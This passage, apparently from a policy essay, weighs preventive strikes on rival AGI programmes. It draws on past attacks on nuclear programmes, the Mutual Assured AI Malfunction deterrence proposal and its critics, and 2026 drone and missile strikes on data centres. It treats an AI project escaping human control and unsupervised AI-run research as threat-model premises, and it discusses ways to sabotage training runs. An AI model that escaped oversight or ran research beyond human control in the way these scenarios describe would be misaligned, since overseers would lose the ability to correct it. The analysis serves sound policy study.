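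If the Chinese government learned of American plans to bomb its data centres, it would have reason to hide and protect the centres and to develop AI faster, which would make later American estimates less reliable. A private exercise carries less of this risk than a public plan, and it might persuade officials that the available strikes would delay China too little to justify a war.

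## How governments decided whether to attack nuclear programmes

No state has openly attacked a rival to stop it from developing AGI, but several have attacked nuclear programmes or planned to. Declassified documents and historians' work show how much those decisions depended on the variables in Burdette and Demelash's framework: the expected shift in power, the chance of success, the costs and the expectation of conflict.

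### The American debate about the Soviet Union

In the late 1940s the United States had an unusually strong motive for a preventive attack on the Soviet Union, because it alone had atomic bombs and its military leaders expected to lose that monopoly. In January 1947 Albert Wedemeyer, the US Army's director of plans, warned that the Soviet Union would have atomic weapons within a few years and could then inflict a catastrophic defeat in a surprise attack.

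*Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) shows that several senior American figures wanted to strike first. In December 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini proposed redefining aggression so that American forces could attack before an enemy did serious damage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, marked those paragraphs for President Truman's attention and did not try to discredit them. General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, argued that building a force meant to destroy the United States was itself an act of war. When he publicly recommended a preventive war in 1950, the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. Truman later wrote against the idea, arguing that war prevents only peace.

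The military prospects were poor. In 1949 the Harmon Report, a study for the Joint Chiefs, estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry. It found that the attacks would do little to weaken the Soviet people's will to fight and might even strengthen it. Meanwhile, the Soviet army could overrun much of Western Europe.

After the first Soviet atomic test, Truman ordered a review of American strategy. The resulting National Security Council report, *NSC 68* of April 1950, compared four courses: current policy, isolation, war and a rapid military build-up. It rejected preventive war partly because atomic bombs alone would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and it could still take most or all of Eurasia. Officials also thought that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that many people in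 allied countries would doubt the war was just. They still allowed for a pre-emptive strike if a Soviet attack was on its way or about to come.

American planners kept to this position even as they grew more worried. In a draft policy of December 1954, the planning board of the National Security Council (1954) expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years. It judged that only an agreement or large-scale military action could stop the growth of Soviet nuclear forces, and that starting such action was unacceptable to both the United States and its main allies. A later National Security Council report took the same position on Chinese military power.

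The United States expected a large shift in power and a lasting conflict, but did not attack. Policymakers doubted that an attack would bring a quick victory, and they expected Western Europe to suffer most of the damage.

### Kennedy, Johnson and China

President Kennedy was more alarmed by China's nuclear programme than many of his analysts were. Burr and Richelson (2000) report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that one adviser recalled that Kennedy thought a Chinese test would probably be the worst event of the 1960s. In January 1963 his national security assistant, McGeorge Bundy, told the director of the CIA that Kennedy would find a nuclear China intolerable. Another official remembered the president wondering aloud whether an "anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese facilities.

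American intelligence about those facilities was poor. Analysts assumed that China would use plutonium in its first bomb, and they mistook a plant at Baotou for a plutonium reactor. But China was enriching uranium at Lanzhou, in a plant they thought was unfinished. In August 1964 they identified a nuclear test site in satellite photographs, but still expected no test before 1965 because they thought China lacked the plutonium.

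The administration considered a wide range of options:

- In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed measures that included propaganda, a blockade, sabotage, conventional air attacks and a tactical nuclear strike. They thought military action would be much more effective with Soviet support.
- In July Kennedy told his envoy to Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest and said that a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained.
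- In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy, wary of repeating the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, asked whether the Chinese would shoot down planes carrying 300 to 500 men to Baotou.
- In December the Joint Chiefs completed a plan for a conventional air attack. It needed a large number of flights, and they proposed looking into a nuclear attack as well.

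Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was the first civilian official to study in detail whether the benefits of attacking China's nuclear programme would outweigh the harms, which he did in two papers. In October 1963 he argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could strike China but China could not strike American territory. He expected China to use the bomb mainly as a deterrent.

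Johnson's second paper, from April 1964, assessed the attack. Destroying the facilities would remove an immediate reason for India to build a bomb, but it would delay China by perhaps only four or five years. American bombers might miss undiscovered sites. China would probably rebuild underground, and it might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases. A hundred Taiwanese saboteurs could badly damage a plant but not destroy it completely.

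On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson accepted his advisers' recommendation not to attack China's nuclear facilities without provocation. The advisers left open an attack if war with China began for other reasons, and suggested asking the Soviet Union again about joint action. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador told Bundy that Chinese nuclear weapons were of no importance to either superpower. China tested its bomb on 16 October, and the debris showed that it contained uranium. A raid on Baotou alone would have left the uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou intact.

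Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack on China's nuclear programme would undoubtedly have done far more harm than good. China did not turn on its neighbours as Kennedy had feared, and under President Nixon the United States and China began to repair their relations. But the fear that other countries would follow China had some basis, since India tested a nuclear device in 1974.

Robert Johnson's work suggests that careful analysis can reduce the temptation to attack a nuclear programme by lowering estimates of both the danger it poses and the benefits of an attack. His influence on the final decision is hard to measure, because the president was also facing an election and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. George Rathjens, an arms control official, disagreed with Johnson, arguing that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt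 China.

### Soviet soundings about China in 1969

Five years later the Soviet Union sounded out the United States about the same kind of attack. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over a border island in March 1969. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet diplomat in Washington, asked a State Department official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear facilities. He suggested that this would eliminate the Chinese nuclear threat for decades and weaken Mao Zedong's hold on power.

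China already had a small nuclear arsenal and had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967. If a Soviet attack had missed even a few weapons, China could have used them to destroy a Soviet city. The Nixon administration did not encourage an attack, and in September 1969 a senior official said publicly that the United States would be deeply concerned if the conflict escalated. The Soviet premier met his Chinese counterpart in Beijing that month, and border talks began in October. Chinese leaders still feared an attack enough to leave the capital and put their forces on alert.

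It isn't clear how close the Soviet Union came to attacking China's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann describes the plan as serious in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, while Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviet Union intended to carry out its threats. The threats may have frightened China into negotiating, if that was their aim, but they also gave Chinese leaders a reason to seek better relations with the United States.

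### Israel's attacks on Iraq and Syria

Israel attacked Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad, fearing that a nuclear-armed Iraq would threaten its existence. Iraq had fought Israel in 1948 and 1973, and Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said after the attack that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and caused another Holocaust. France had supplied the reactor for civilian use, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was responsible for inspecting it.

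Before attacking, Israel pressed France to cancel the project and, in 1977, asked Iran about a joint attack. Iranian aircraft bombed the reactor in 1980, early in the Iran-Iraq War, but did only minor damage. Israeli planners wanted to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it later could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on 7 June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. The UN Security Council condemned the attack, but Iraq, still at war with Iran, did not retaliate.

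The attack appears to have driven Iraq towards a larger and more secret effort. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, found that Iraq's work towards a bomb had lacked firm direction before 1981. After the attack, Saddam released the physicist Jafar Dhia Jafar from detention, and Jafar led a secret programme to enrich uranium. By one widely cited estimate, the nuclear workforce grew from about 400 people to about 7,000. Fuhrmann notes that some Iraqi facilities survived the American bombing of 1991 partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were.

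Iraq lost its main route to plutonium in the attack and still had no bomb ten years later, as defenders of the attack can point out. But inspectors and French technicians would have made it hard for Iraq to use Osirak for weapons without being noticed, and after Israel destroyed the reactor, Iraq turned to methods that outsiders could not watch. Iraq might have done this eventually anyway, given its war with Iran, so the attack probably affected the timing and scale of the secret programme more than whether Iraq had one.

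In 2007 Israel discovered that Syria was building a reactor at al Kibar with North Korean help. American intelligence agencies agreed that it was a reactor, but they had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor. Bush wrote in his memoir, which Fuhrmann quotes, that the mission would have been easy but that an unannounced attack would cause "severe blowback".

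Israel bombed the reactor on its own that September, before it was operational. The Israeli government stayed silent, which made it easier for Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, not to retaliate. Syria bulldozed the site, few leaders condemned Israel, and there is no public evidence that Syria built a larger secret programme. The United States and Israel had similar information about al Kibar but chose differently, probably because Israel had much more to fear from a Syrian bomb.

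### The attacks on Iran in 2025 and 2026

Iran's programme was a harder target. Iraq's programme had depended on a single facility, Osirak, and Syria's on al Kibar, whereas Fuhrmann had listed six Iranian facilities that an attacker would probably need to destroy. The enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom, was deep inside a mountain.

By June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if it enriched the material further. American intelligence officials had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a weapon. Israeli leaders thought Iran could complete the remaining steps too quickly for Israel to risk waiting. They also saw an opportunity to attack because Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences the year before. Israel attacked on 13 June, two days before a planned round of talks between Iran and the United States.

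Israel lacked bombs that could reach Fordow, so the operation's success depended partly on the United States. On 22 June American bombers dropped 14 bombs of about 13.6 tonnes each on Fordow and another enrichment plant at Natanz, while cruise missiles hit a nuclear site at Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" the facilities. A preliminary American intelligence assessment estimated that it had delayed the programme by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated up to two years. After the attack, Iran suspended its cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the enriched uranium was. The attackers therefore lost their best source of information about what remained of the programme.

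On 28 February 2026, while talks were again under way, the United States and Israel began a much wider war. They also attacked Iran's missile forces and its leaders, and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran attacked Israel and several Gulf states and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, a form of retaliation that Fuhrmann had warned about years earlier. The war began only eight months after a strike that was supposed to have removed the nuclear danger. This doesn't prove that the strike failed, because the nuclear programme was only one reason for the war.

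### What a larger set of cases shows

Historians tend to study dramatic cases, so relying on a few famous ones could mislead. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) tried to collect every instance from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so. They then used statistical models to test which conditions made either more likely.

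They found three such conditions: a history of violent conflict between the two states, a highly autocratic government in the state with the nuclear programme, and divergent foreign policy interests. The coefficient for violent conflict, which measures its estimated effect in the model, was 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. This gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.9 to 4.8, so the link is clearly positive but its size is very uncertain. Fox and colleagues reproduced the coefficient in 2020 with the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

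Most surprisingly, Fuhrmann and Kreps found little evidence that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deters attacks. States accept serious consequences if they believe a particular country's nuclear weapons would greatly threaten them.

This seems to conflict with the American documents, which give a lot of weight to the risks of attacking, and with Fuhrmann's later judgement that such risks helped stop American attacks on China and North Korea. Perhaps fear leads governments to draw up plans, while risk and feasibility help decide whether they carry them out. In the 1980s, for example, India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved an attack on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. India feared international condemnation, among other things. The dataset includes serious plans as well as attacks, so it may be more useful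 for explaining which programmes frighten rivals than which ones they bomb.

States have rarely attacked nuclear programmes in peacetime. Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that states targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, but most of these attacks took place during wars already under way. In the Second World War, for example, Allied commandos and bombers repeatedly attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research. A state already at war has less to lose from such an attack. This is also why American officials in 1964 were willing to reconsider bombing China's facilities if fighting broke out.

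### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of the conditions that Fuhrmann and Kreps identified already apply to the United States and China. American and Chinese troops fought in Korea, China has an autocratic government, and the two countries disagree over Taiwan and much else. On this evidence, the United States would be more likely to consider attacking China's AI programme than the reverse, because a democratic target seems less threatening. However, a rival's elections may do little to reassure a state that fears subjugation.

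Intelligence failures are also likely to recur with AI. American analysts misjudged how China was making its bomb even though they knew the two main ways to produce the fissile material and had photographs of the plants. An AI developer's most important advance might be an algorithm, which satellites can't photograph. The Iraqi and Iranian cases suggest that an attack could make intelligence worse by pushing the work into secret facilities and ending any access outsiders had.

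No test score or amount of computing power is an agreed threshold for AGI in the way that a nuclear test or a stock of weapons-grade uranium is for nuclear weapons. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly the amount from which a country could make a bomb. Without such a threshold for AI, leaders could stretch the definition of aggression, as Anderson did, and treat training a powerful model as an act of war. But the lack of a clear moment to strike could also make them hesitate.

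Iran had spent years enriching a limited stock of uranium, which it had to protect or move. Copies of a finished AI model, however, can survive elsewhere, so bombing would do more to slow the training of new models, or to limit how many copies a country can run, than to eliminate an existing model.

Large data centres are easy to find, but a leading AI power has many of them. In that respect its programme resembles Iran's more than Iraq's in 1981. The closest equivalent to the Osirak reactor is the small group of chip factories in Taiwan. Neither the United States nor China could destroy them without attacking a third party and cutting off much of the world's chip supply. Chips already installed would also keep working.

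Governments ran the nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, but companies own most leading AI data centres. They use them to serve foreign customers as well as for research, so an attack could harm people in many countries, including the attacker's own. Instead of attacking, a rival could ask a government to restrain one company, which the government might accept more readily than giving up a national programme. However, the government might also know less about what the company was doing than about a programme of its own.

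Delaying a rival would also serve a different purpose in a race to build AGI. Israel and the United States already had nuclear weapons and wanted to keep others from getting them, so a delay was useful mainly if the rival's government or intentions changed in the meantime. A state racing to build AGI could use a delay to finish first. Even a six-month delay might then seem worth a great risk, although the target could respond by speeding up, as Iraq did.

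The United States and China both already have nuclear weapons, and this is the most important difference between their situation and the earlier attacks on nuclear programmes. Iraq, Syria and Iran had none, and each faced at least one attacker that did. The American debate after the Soviet test of 1949 and the Soviet threats against China in 1969 are closer precedents, and neither led to an attack. Two cases can't establish a rule, and in both, leaders expected some enemy weapons to survive a first strike. If AI led leaders to stop expecting that, these precedents would be much less reassuring.

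## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state that doesn't want to attack a rival's AI programme can still threaten to, hoping that the rival never gives it a reason. In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a system of such threats, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). This is the system whose chances Delaney estimated. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

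The argument has five premises:

1. One state's superintelligence project threatens every rival. If it succeeds, its owner could dominate them, and if it escapes control, they suffer the disaster too.
2. Rivals can see the project coming.
3. Rivals can disable it.
4. Rivals would disable it, because they fear domination or disaster more than a confrontation.
5. Every state knows this, so none makes a bid for AI dominance.

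In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend these premises against critics. They argue that spies can learn a lot because security at most AI companies is lax. The companies' data centres hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even allies would have reason to worry about a project its owner might not be able to control. A government can therefore accept the first premise without believing that superintelligence would obey anyone.

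The first four premises describe a motive for preventive attack, and only the fifth turns that motive into deterrence. If a state makes the bid anyway, its rivals have to carry out the sabotage, which could start a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible responses as an escalation ladder. It rises from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres to wider hostilities. A state that starts near the bottom gives its rival a chance to back down. The proposal also includes measures to keep the arrangement stable:

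- Governments tell each other which AI activities would provoke sabotage, and refine these limits over time.
- Developers build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians.
- Governments learn to tell dangerous projects from ordinary ones, so that nobody attacks a centre that merely runs a chatbot.
- States avoid hardening their projects against sabotage in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation.
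- Inspections, and methods for checking where chips are, gradually replace spying.

Restraint in hardening data centres against sabotage has a Cold War precedent. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, which left each open to the other's retaliation. Unlike missile defences, which have one purpose, the guards and backup systems at a data centre also protect it from thieves, terrorists and storms. A rival would therefore find it hard to tell ordinary security from preparation for a bid for AI dominance.

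### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side has a second-strike capability. The two arrangements differ in most other respects:

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| What the threat would destroy | the attacker's cities and armed forces | the rival's AI project |
| When a state would carry it out | after a nuclear attack | before the project succeeds |
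| How visible the trigger is | hard to miss | a judgement from incomplete intelligence |
| How the threat works | by punishing the attacker | mainly by preventing success, though the top of the ladder adds punishment |

Unlike mutual assured destruction (MAD), which depends on weapons that would survive an attack, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on AI projects being vulnerable to one. Under MAD, a submarine commander can also retaliate days after a nuclear attack, but a threat to sabotage an AI project may be useless once the project has succeeded. A state that makes this threat therefore has to act early, when it knows least about the project.

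Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the structures differ. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme and describe it as pre-emption, although much of this sabotage would be preventive rather than pre-emptive. They hope MAIM would hold for some years, until states could agree on something easier to verify.

The comparison with Iran is discouraging, because sabotage and threats did not persuade it to give up enriching uranium before the attacks of 2025 and 2026. Although the Iranian case is evidence that force can delay a programme, it provides little evidence that the threat of force makes a government stop.

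### Whether rivals could see the project coming

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often misjudge each other's progress. Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than its American competitors, and senior American officials said they were surprised. Progress could also come in bursts too quick for spies to follow. Spies would have many places to watch, since at least a dozen American laboratories are developing frontier models, many of them at several sites. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who monitors a project can steal from it. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point also questions whether a great power would recognise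 the critical threshold before a rival crossed it.

In Arnold's example of a false alarm, American officials see China stockpiling advanced chips and sabotage what turns out to be a national cloud computing service. Such errors could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a rival has a 5 per cent chance each year of being close to a decisive breakthrough, and a spy agency raises the alarm in 90 per cent of the years when the danger is real and 10 per cent of the years when it isn't. Only about 32 per cent of its alarms would be correct. If the agency demanded stronger evidence, it might raise the alarm in 60 per cent of the dangerous years and 2 per cent of the others. About 61 per cent of its alarms would then be correct, but it would miss the danger in 40 per cent of the dangerous years.

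Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce the problem. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand those inspections. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that this is circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish activity it can't observe, and it needs the inspections to observe that activity. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, such as other industries, but that would look much more like blackmail.

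This objection still holds, because a rival's project would be hard to see even if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race without MAIM would be just as opaque. Voluntary disclosure helps a little. METR's assessment, even with its redactions, gave foreign governments some idea of how fast Anthropic was moving, but a state trying to hide its project would publish far less.

### Where to draw the line

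Deterrence also requires each side to know what it must not do. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AIs carry out AI research with no human involvement. He expects such a recursion to last for months and to be visible enough for rivals to disrupt it.

Abecassis thinks this line is too close to the danger. A company could legitimately run a large workforce of AI programmers and then switch them to designing their own successors, leaving rivals little time to react. It could also cross the line gradually. Developers can't avoid the line just by working on something else, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at AI research too. They also can't predict exactly how capable their next model will be, and they can often improve it after training.

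In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They also deny that a red line has to be precise. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, and no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Courts enforce laws that forbid "unreasonable" conduct without listing every example. Governments could clarify a vague limit in talks, and a state could use minor sabotage to warn a rival that it had gone too far.

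Deterrence can work without precise limits, but the power grid example makes MAIM look easier than it is. Everyone would notice if the grid failed, and the country that made the threat would be the victim. By contrast, a company automates its research gradually, inside its own buildings, and mostly for commercial reasons. Even METR could only estimate how much AI contributed to Anthropic's progress. A foreign government would have to make the same estimate without METR's access, then decide whether to attack based on it.

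Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Both are easier to monitor than research, and an attack there could prevent more. But the world would lose many benefits of AI or get them later. A government might also struggle to convince anyone that it would risk war over chips that had not yet been used to train anything dangerous.

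### Whether sabotage would do enough

Sabotage might only slow a determined rival. Abecassis notes that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could often detect interference and restart from an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. AI chips come in different designs and belong to different operators, who could turn off the power before an attack spread to every chip.

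Abecassis has also seen players in tabletop exercises repeatedly sabotage each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed both sides' projects but didn't stop them. If each side lost two months in every six, a two-year project would take three years, and whoever was ahead at the start would still finish first.

Whether the prospect of sabotage deters a bid depends on what the state expects to gain. In the following invented example, a successful bid is worth 100 to the state, sabotage that stops the bid costs it 10, and holding back is worth 0. If s is the chance that sabotage succeeds, the state expects 100(1 − s) − 10s from the bid. It holds back only if s is above 100/110, or about 91 per cent. The other rows each change one assumption:

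| Assumption | Chance of successful sabotage needed to deter the bid |
|---|---|
| The original numbers | 91% |
| Rivals add punishment, so a failed bid costs 100 | 50% |
| The danger of losing control lowers the value of finishing to 10 | 50% |
| Holding back also costs 10 | 100% |

The second row illustrates Abecassis's worry that MAIM would come to depend on punishment. If sabotage can't stop a project reliably, states have to threaten attacks on other things their rival values, and such threats are more likely to escalate. The third row supports Hendrycks and colleagues' argument, because a government that fears losing control of superintelligence needs much less deterring.

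The last row corresponds to an objection by RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr. They argue that a state loses about as much by halting its own project as by having it sabotaged, so it has nothing to lose by trying and only the certainty of failure would stop it. A state loses less by halting if it is confident that its rivals are holding back too, which weakens the objection but means that MAIM depends on trust as well as threats.

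Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state that refuses to stop. Threats directed at an intelligence recursion might persuade the state to choose a less dangerous method. The state would also have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and its refusal to negotiate would alert its rivals. These benefits are real, but they only slow and steer a race. Hendrycks and Khoja also have to set aside the fifth premise, that no state would make the bid, to claim them.

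*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, raises other doubts. The United States and China seem to be only months apart, so perhaps neither can gain a decisive lead. Governments may also lack the foresight to act in time, and the victim of sabotage may not know whom to retaliate against.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a much larger one, and that military and intelligence analysts already understand the stakes. They also say that MAIM needs neither retaliation nor attribution, because a state can be deterred by the likelihood that its project will fail, whoever causes the failure. They are right about retaliation, but attribution matters more than they suggest because low-level sabotage also has to serve as a warning. A state won't get that warning if its engineers blame a burnt-out cooling system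 on bad luck or on the wrong country.

### Escalation and existing incentives

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also warn that a state might attack too early because of poor intelligence, and they call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider the threat self-defence. In their view, the coercive act is a bid for total dominance, which other states could treat as an act of war. General Orvil Anderson reasoned similarly about the Soviet atomic programme, and his argument would have justified attacking a country that had not attacked anyone. Arnold describes how a state that thinks its rival is about to sabotage its project may decide to attack first.

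The main reply is that MAIM describes incentives that already exist. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to attack threatening AI projects whether or not anyone proposes a doctrine, so they think many complaints about MAIM are really about racing to superintelligence. They suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' work. On this view, the escalation ladder and inspections give some order to a conflict that would otherwise have none.

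As a prediction, this is plausible but unproven. Spy agencies and military hackers prepare to disrupt rivals' technology even when little is at stake. But in April 2025 Abecassis asked why states weren't already using sabotage to stop AI progress, and since then no state has openly attacked a rival for that purpose. Delaney estimated only about a one-in-four chance that Chinese threats or attacks would slow American AI.

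The reply also does not address the effects of announcing a doctrine. Like a leaked plan to bomb Chinese data centres, an announced doctrine would give the target reason to hide and protect its work. Hendrycks and Khoja would take such hardening, together with a refusal to negotiate, as ample confirmation of belligerent intentions. But a government might do both out of fear, so the doctrine could worsen the security dilemma it is meant to manage. The objection about escalation therefore still holds, though it also applies to rivals sabotaging each other without a declared doctrine. MAIM may be useful mostly for the conversations it recommends, since rivals who had discussed the limits beforehand would be less likely to misread a failed training run or a new data centre.

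### Attacks on data centres in the Iran war

Physical attacks on data centres began in March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. The best-documented attacks were these:

| Date in 2026 | Target | Attacker | Reported damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | two Amazon centres in the United Arab Emirates | Iran | fires, structural damage and loss of power |
| 1–2 March | an Amazon centre in Bahrain | Iran | damage from a drone that hit nearby |
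| 11 March | a Bank Sepah data centre in Tehran | United States and Israel | building destroyed |
| 1 April | an Amazon facility in Bahrain | Iran | fire and temporary disruption |
| 6 April | the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology, Tehran | United States and Israel | servers and research data destroyed |
| 18 and 21 July | a centre in Askar, Bahrain, that hosts Amazon equipment | Iran | damage visible from space |
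| 24 July | an Amazon centre in Zallaq, Bahrain | Iran | damage visible from space |

Amazon first said only that "objects" had struck a data centre in the Emirates. On 2 March it confirmed that drones had hit two data centres there directly and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to W.Media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* identifies the drones that hit the Emirati sites as Shahed 136s and leaves open whether Iran was aiming at the Bahraini site.

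Sources disagree about when some of the attacks happened. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) places the first attack before dawn on 1 March. But Amazon's status page, quoted by 404 Media, put the first impact at about 4.30 a.m. Pacific time, or 4.30 p.m. in the Emirates. A CNN report in Egypt Independent, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), dates the first attack on the Bahraini centre to 30 April. But News On Air's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reported on 3 April that Bahrain's interior ministry had confirmed a fire there at the start of the month. CNN may have taken its date from Amazon's status page, which Capacity found the company had not updated since April.

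The dates of the July attacks come from the conflict monitor ACLED, as reported by ICT Business. Satellite images support Iran's claim that it damaged both sites. The Iranian Revolutionary Guards' claim on 2 April that they had hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai is doubtful. Capacity later treated it as fact, but China Daily (2026) reports that Dubai's government called it false.

Iran's stated reasons concerned the war. The Revolutionary Guards said the April attack was aimed at centres that supported enemy military and intelligence operations. They described the 21 July attack as retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to Mehr News' *Iran strikes Amazon infrastructure in Bahrain*. The claim of military use had some basis, since Amazon holds part of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and Anthropic's Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud,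 helped American forces assess intelligence and identify targets. The cloud also served banks and civilian agencies in the Gulf.

CNN described the American attack on an Iranian data centre as a response to Iran's attacks. 凤凰网's *美伊战事新变化* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of CNN's reporting, identifies the target as a bank's data centre in Tehran. That description matches Bank Sepah, which pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces. American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* says a missile destroyed the building while the bank was processing those salaries. Stratfor's *MENA* (2026) attributes the attack to the United States and Israel jointly.

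The strike on Sharif University came closer to an attack on AI development. The university's computing centre supported Iran's national AI platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). Business Today's *Why Iran’s Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) cites reports that AI systems linked to defence research may have been the target. Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure at Iranian universities. The university's president called the strike an attack on civilian infrastructure and said it had destroyed decades of research data.

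### What the attacks reveal about vulnerability and deterrence

The attacks strengthen the case that rivals can disable a data centre. Iran did it with cheap drones, and an insurance executive told CNN that owners can do little to harden such buildings, which are essentially warehouses full of expensive equipment. The damage can also last. BTW Media reported that Amazon's Bahraini services were still down when the July missiles struck, more than four months after the first attack.

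Disabling a building is much easier than stopping an AI programme. Companies can usually move data and computing work to other centres, and Amazon urged its customers in the region to do so. Anthropic's progress sped up in 2026, although Iran was attacking the company's cloud provider for part of the year. Iran was not trying to stop Anthropic's research, so this is little evidence of how an AI programme would fare against a determined campaign. But the Gulf centres were unusually exposed because they were within range of Iranian drones. China would have to reach data centres in the American interior, whose owners may by then have spread their equipment more widely because of what happened in the Gulf.

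The war is much weaker evidence that threats of sabotage can deter AI development. American and Israeli forces were already bombing Iran, so Iran risked less by attacking a data centre than China would by attacking one in the United States in peacetime. Iran also has no nuclear weapons, and its targets were in neighbouring countries. A Chinese missile strike on a data centre in Virginia would hit a nuclear power, whose leaders might not know what was coming next.

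Iran was also trying to influence a different decision, whether the United States would keep bombing, and its threats did not stop the bombing. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reports that the Revolutionary Guards threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple on 31 March. American and Israeli strikes continued the next day, and Iran attacked the Amazon facility. A memorandum paused the war in June, but the United States resumed its strikes on 8 July, according to Trend's *Iran's IRGC reports strike on U.S. company's data center in Bahrain*. The United States did so even though it knew by then that Iran could and would hit data centres.

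Iran has since repeated the threat. In late November Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" by attacking American-linked data centres in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). If Washington holds back, the threat to data centres may not be the reason, because Iran can also attack American bases and disrupt oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz.

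## How participants decide in simulated AI crises

No government has had to respond to a rival on the verge of AGI, so researchers ask officials and specialists to act out such a crisis. In a policy exercise, participants take the roles of decision-makers, receive fictional news and choose what to do. Armed forces have long used war games in the same way.

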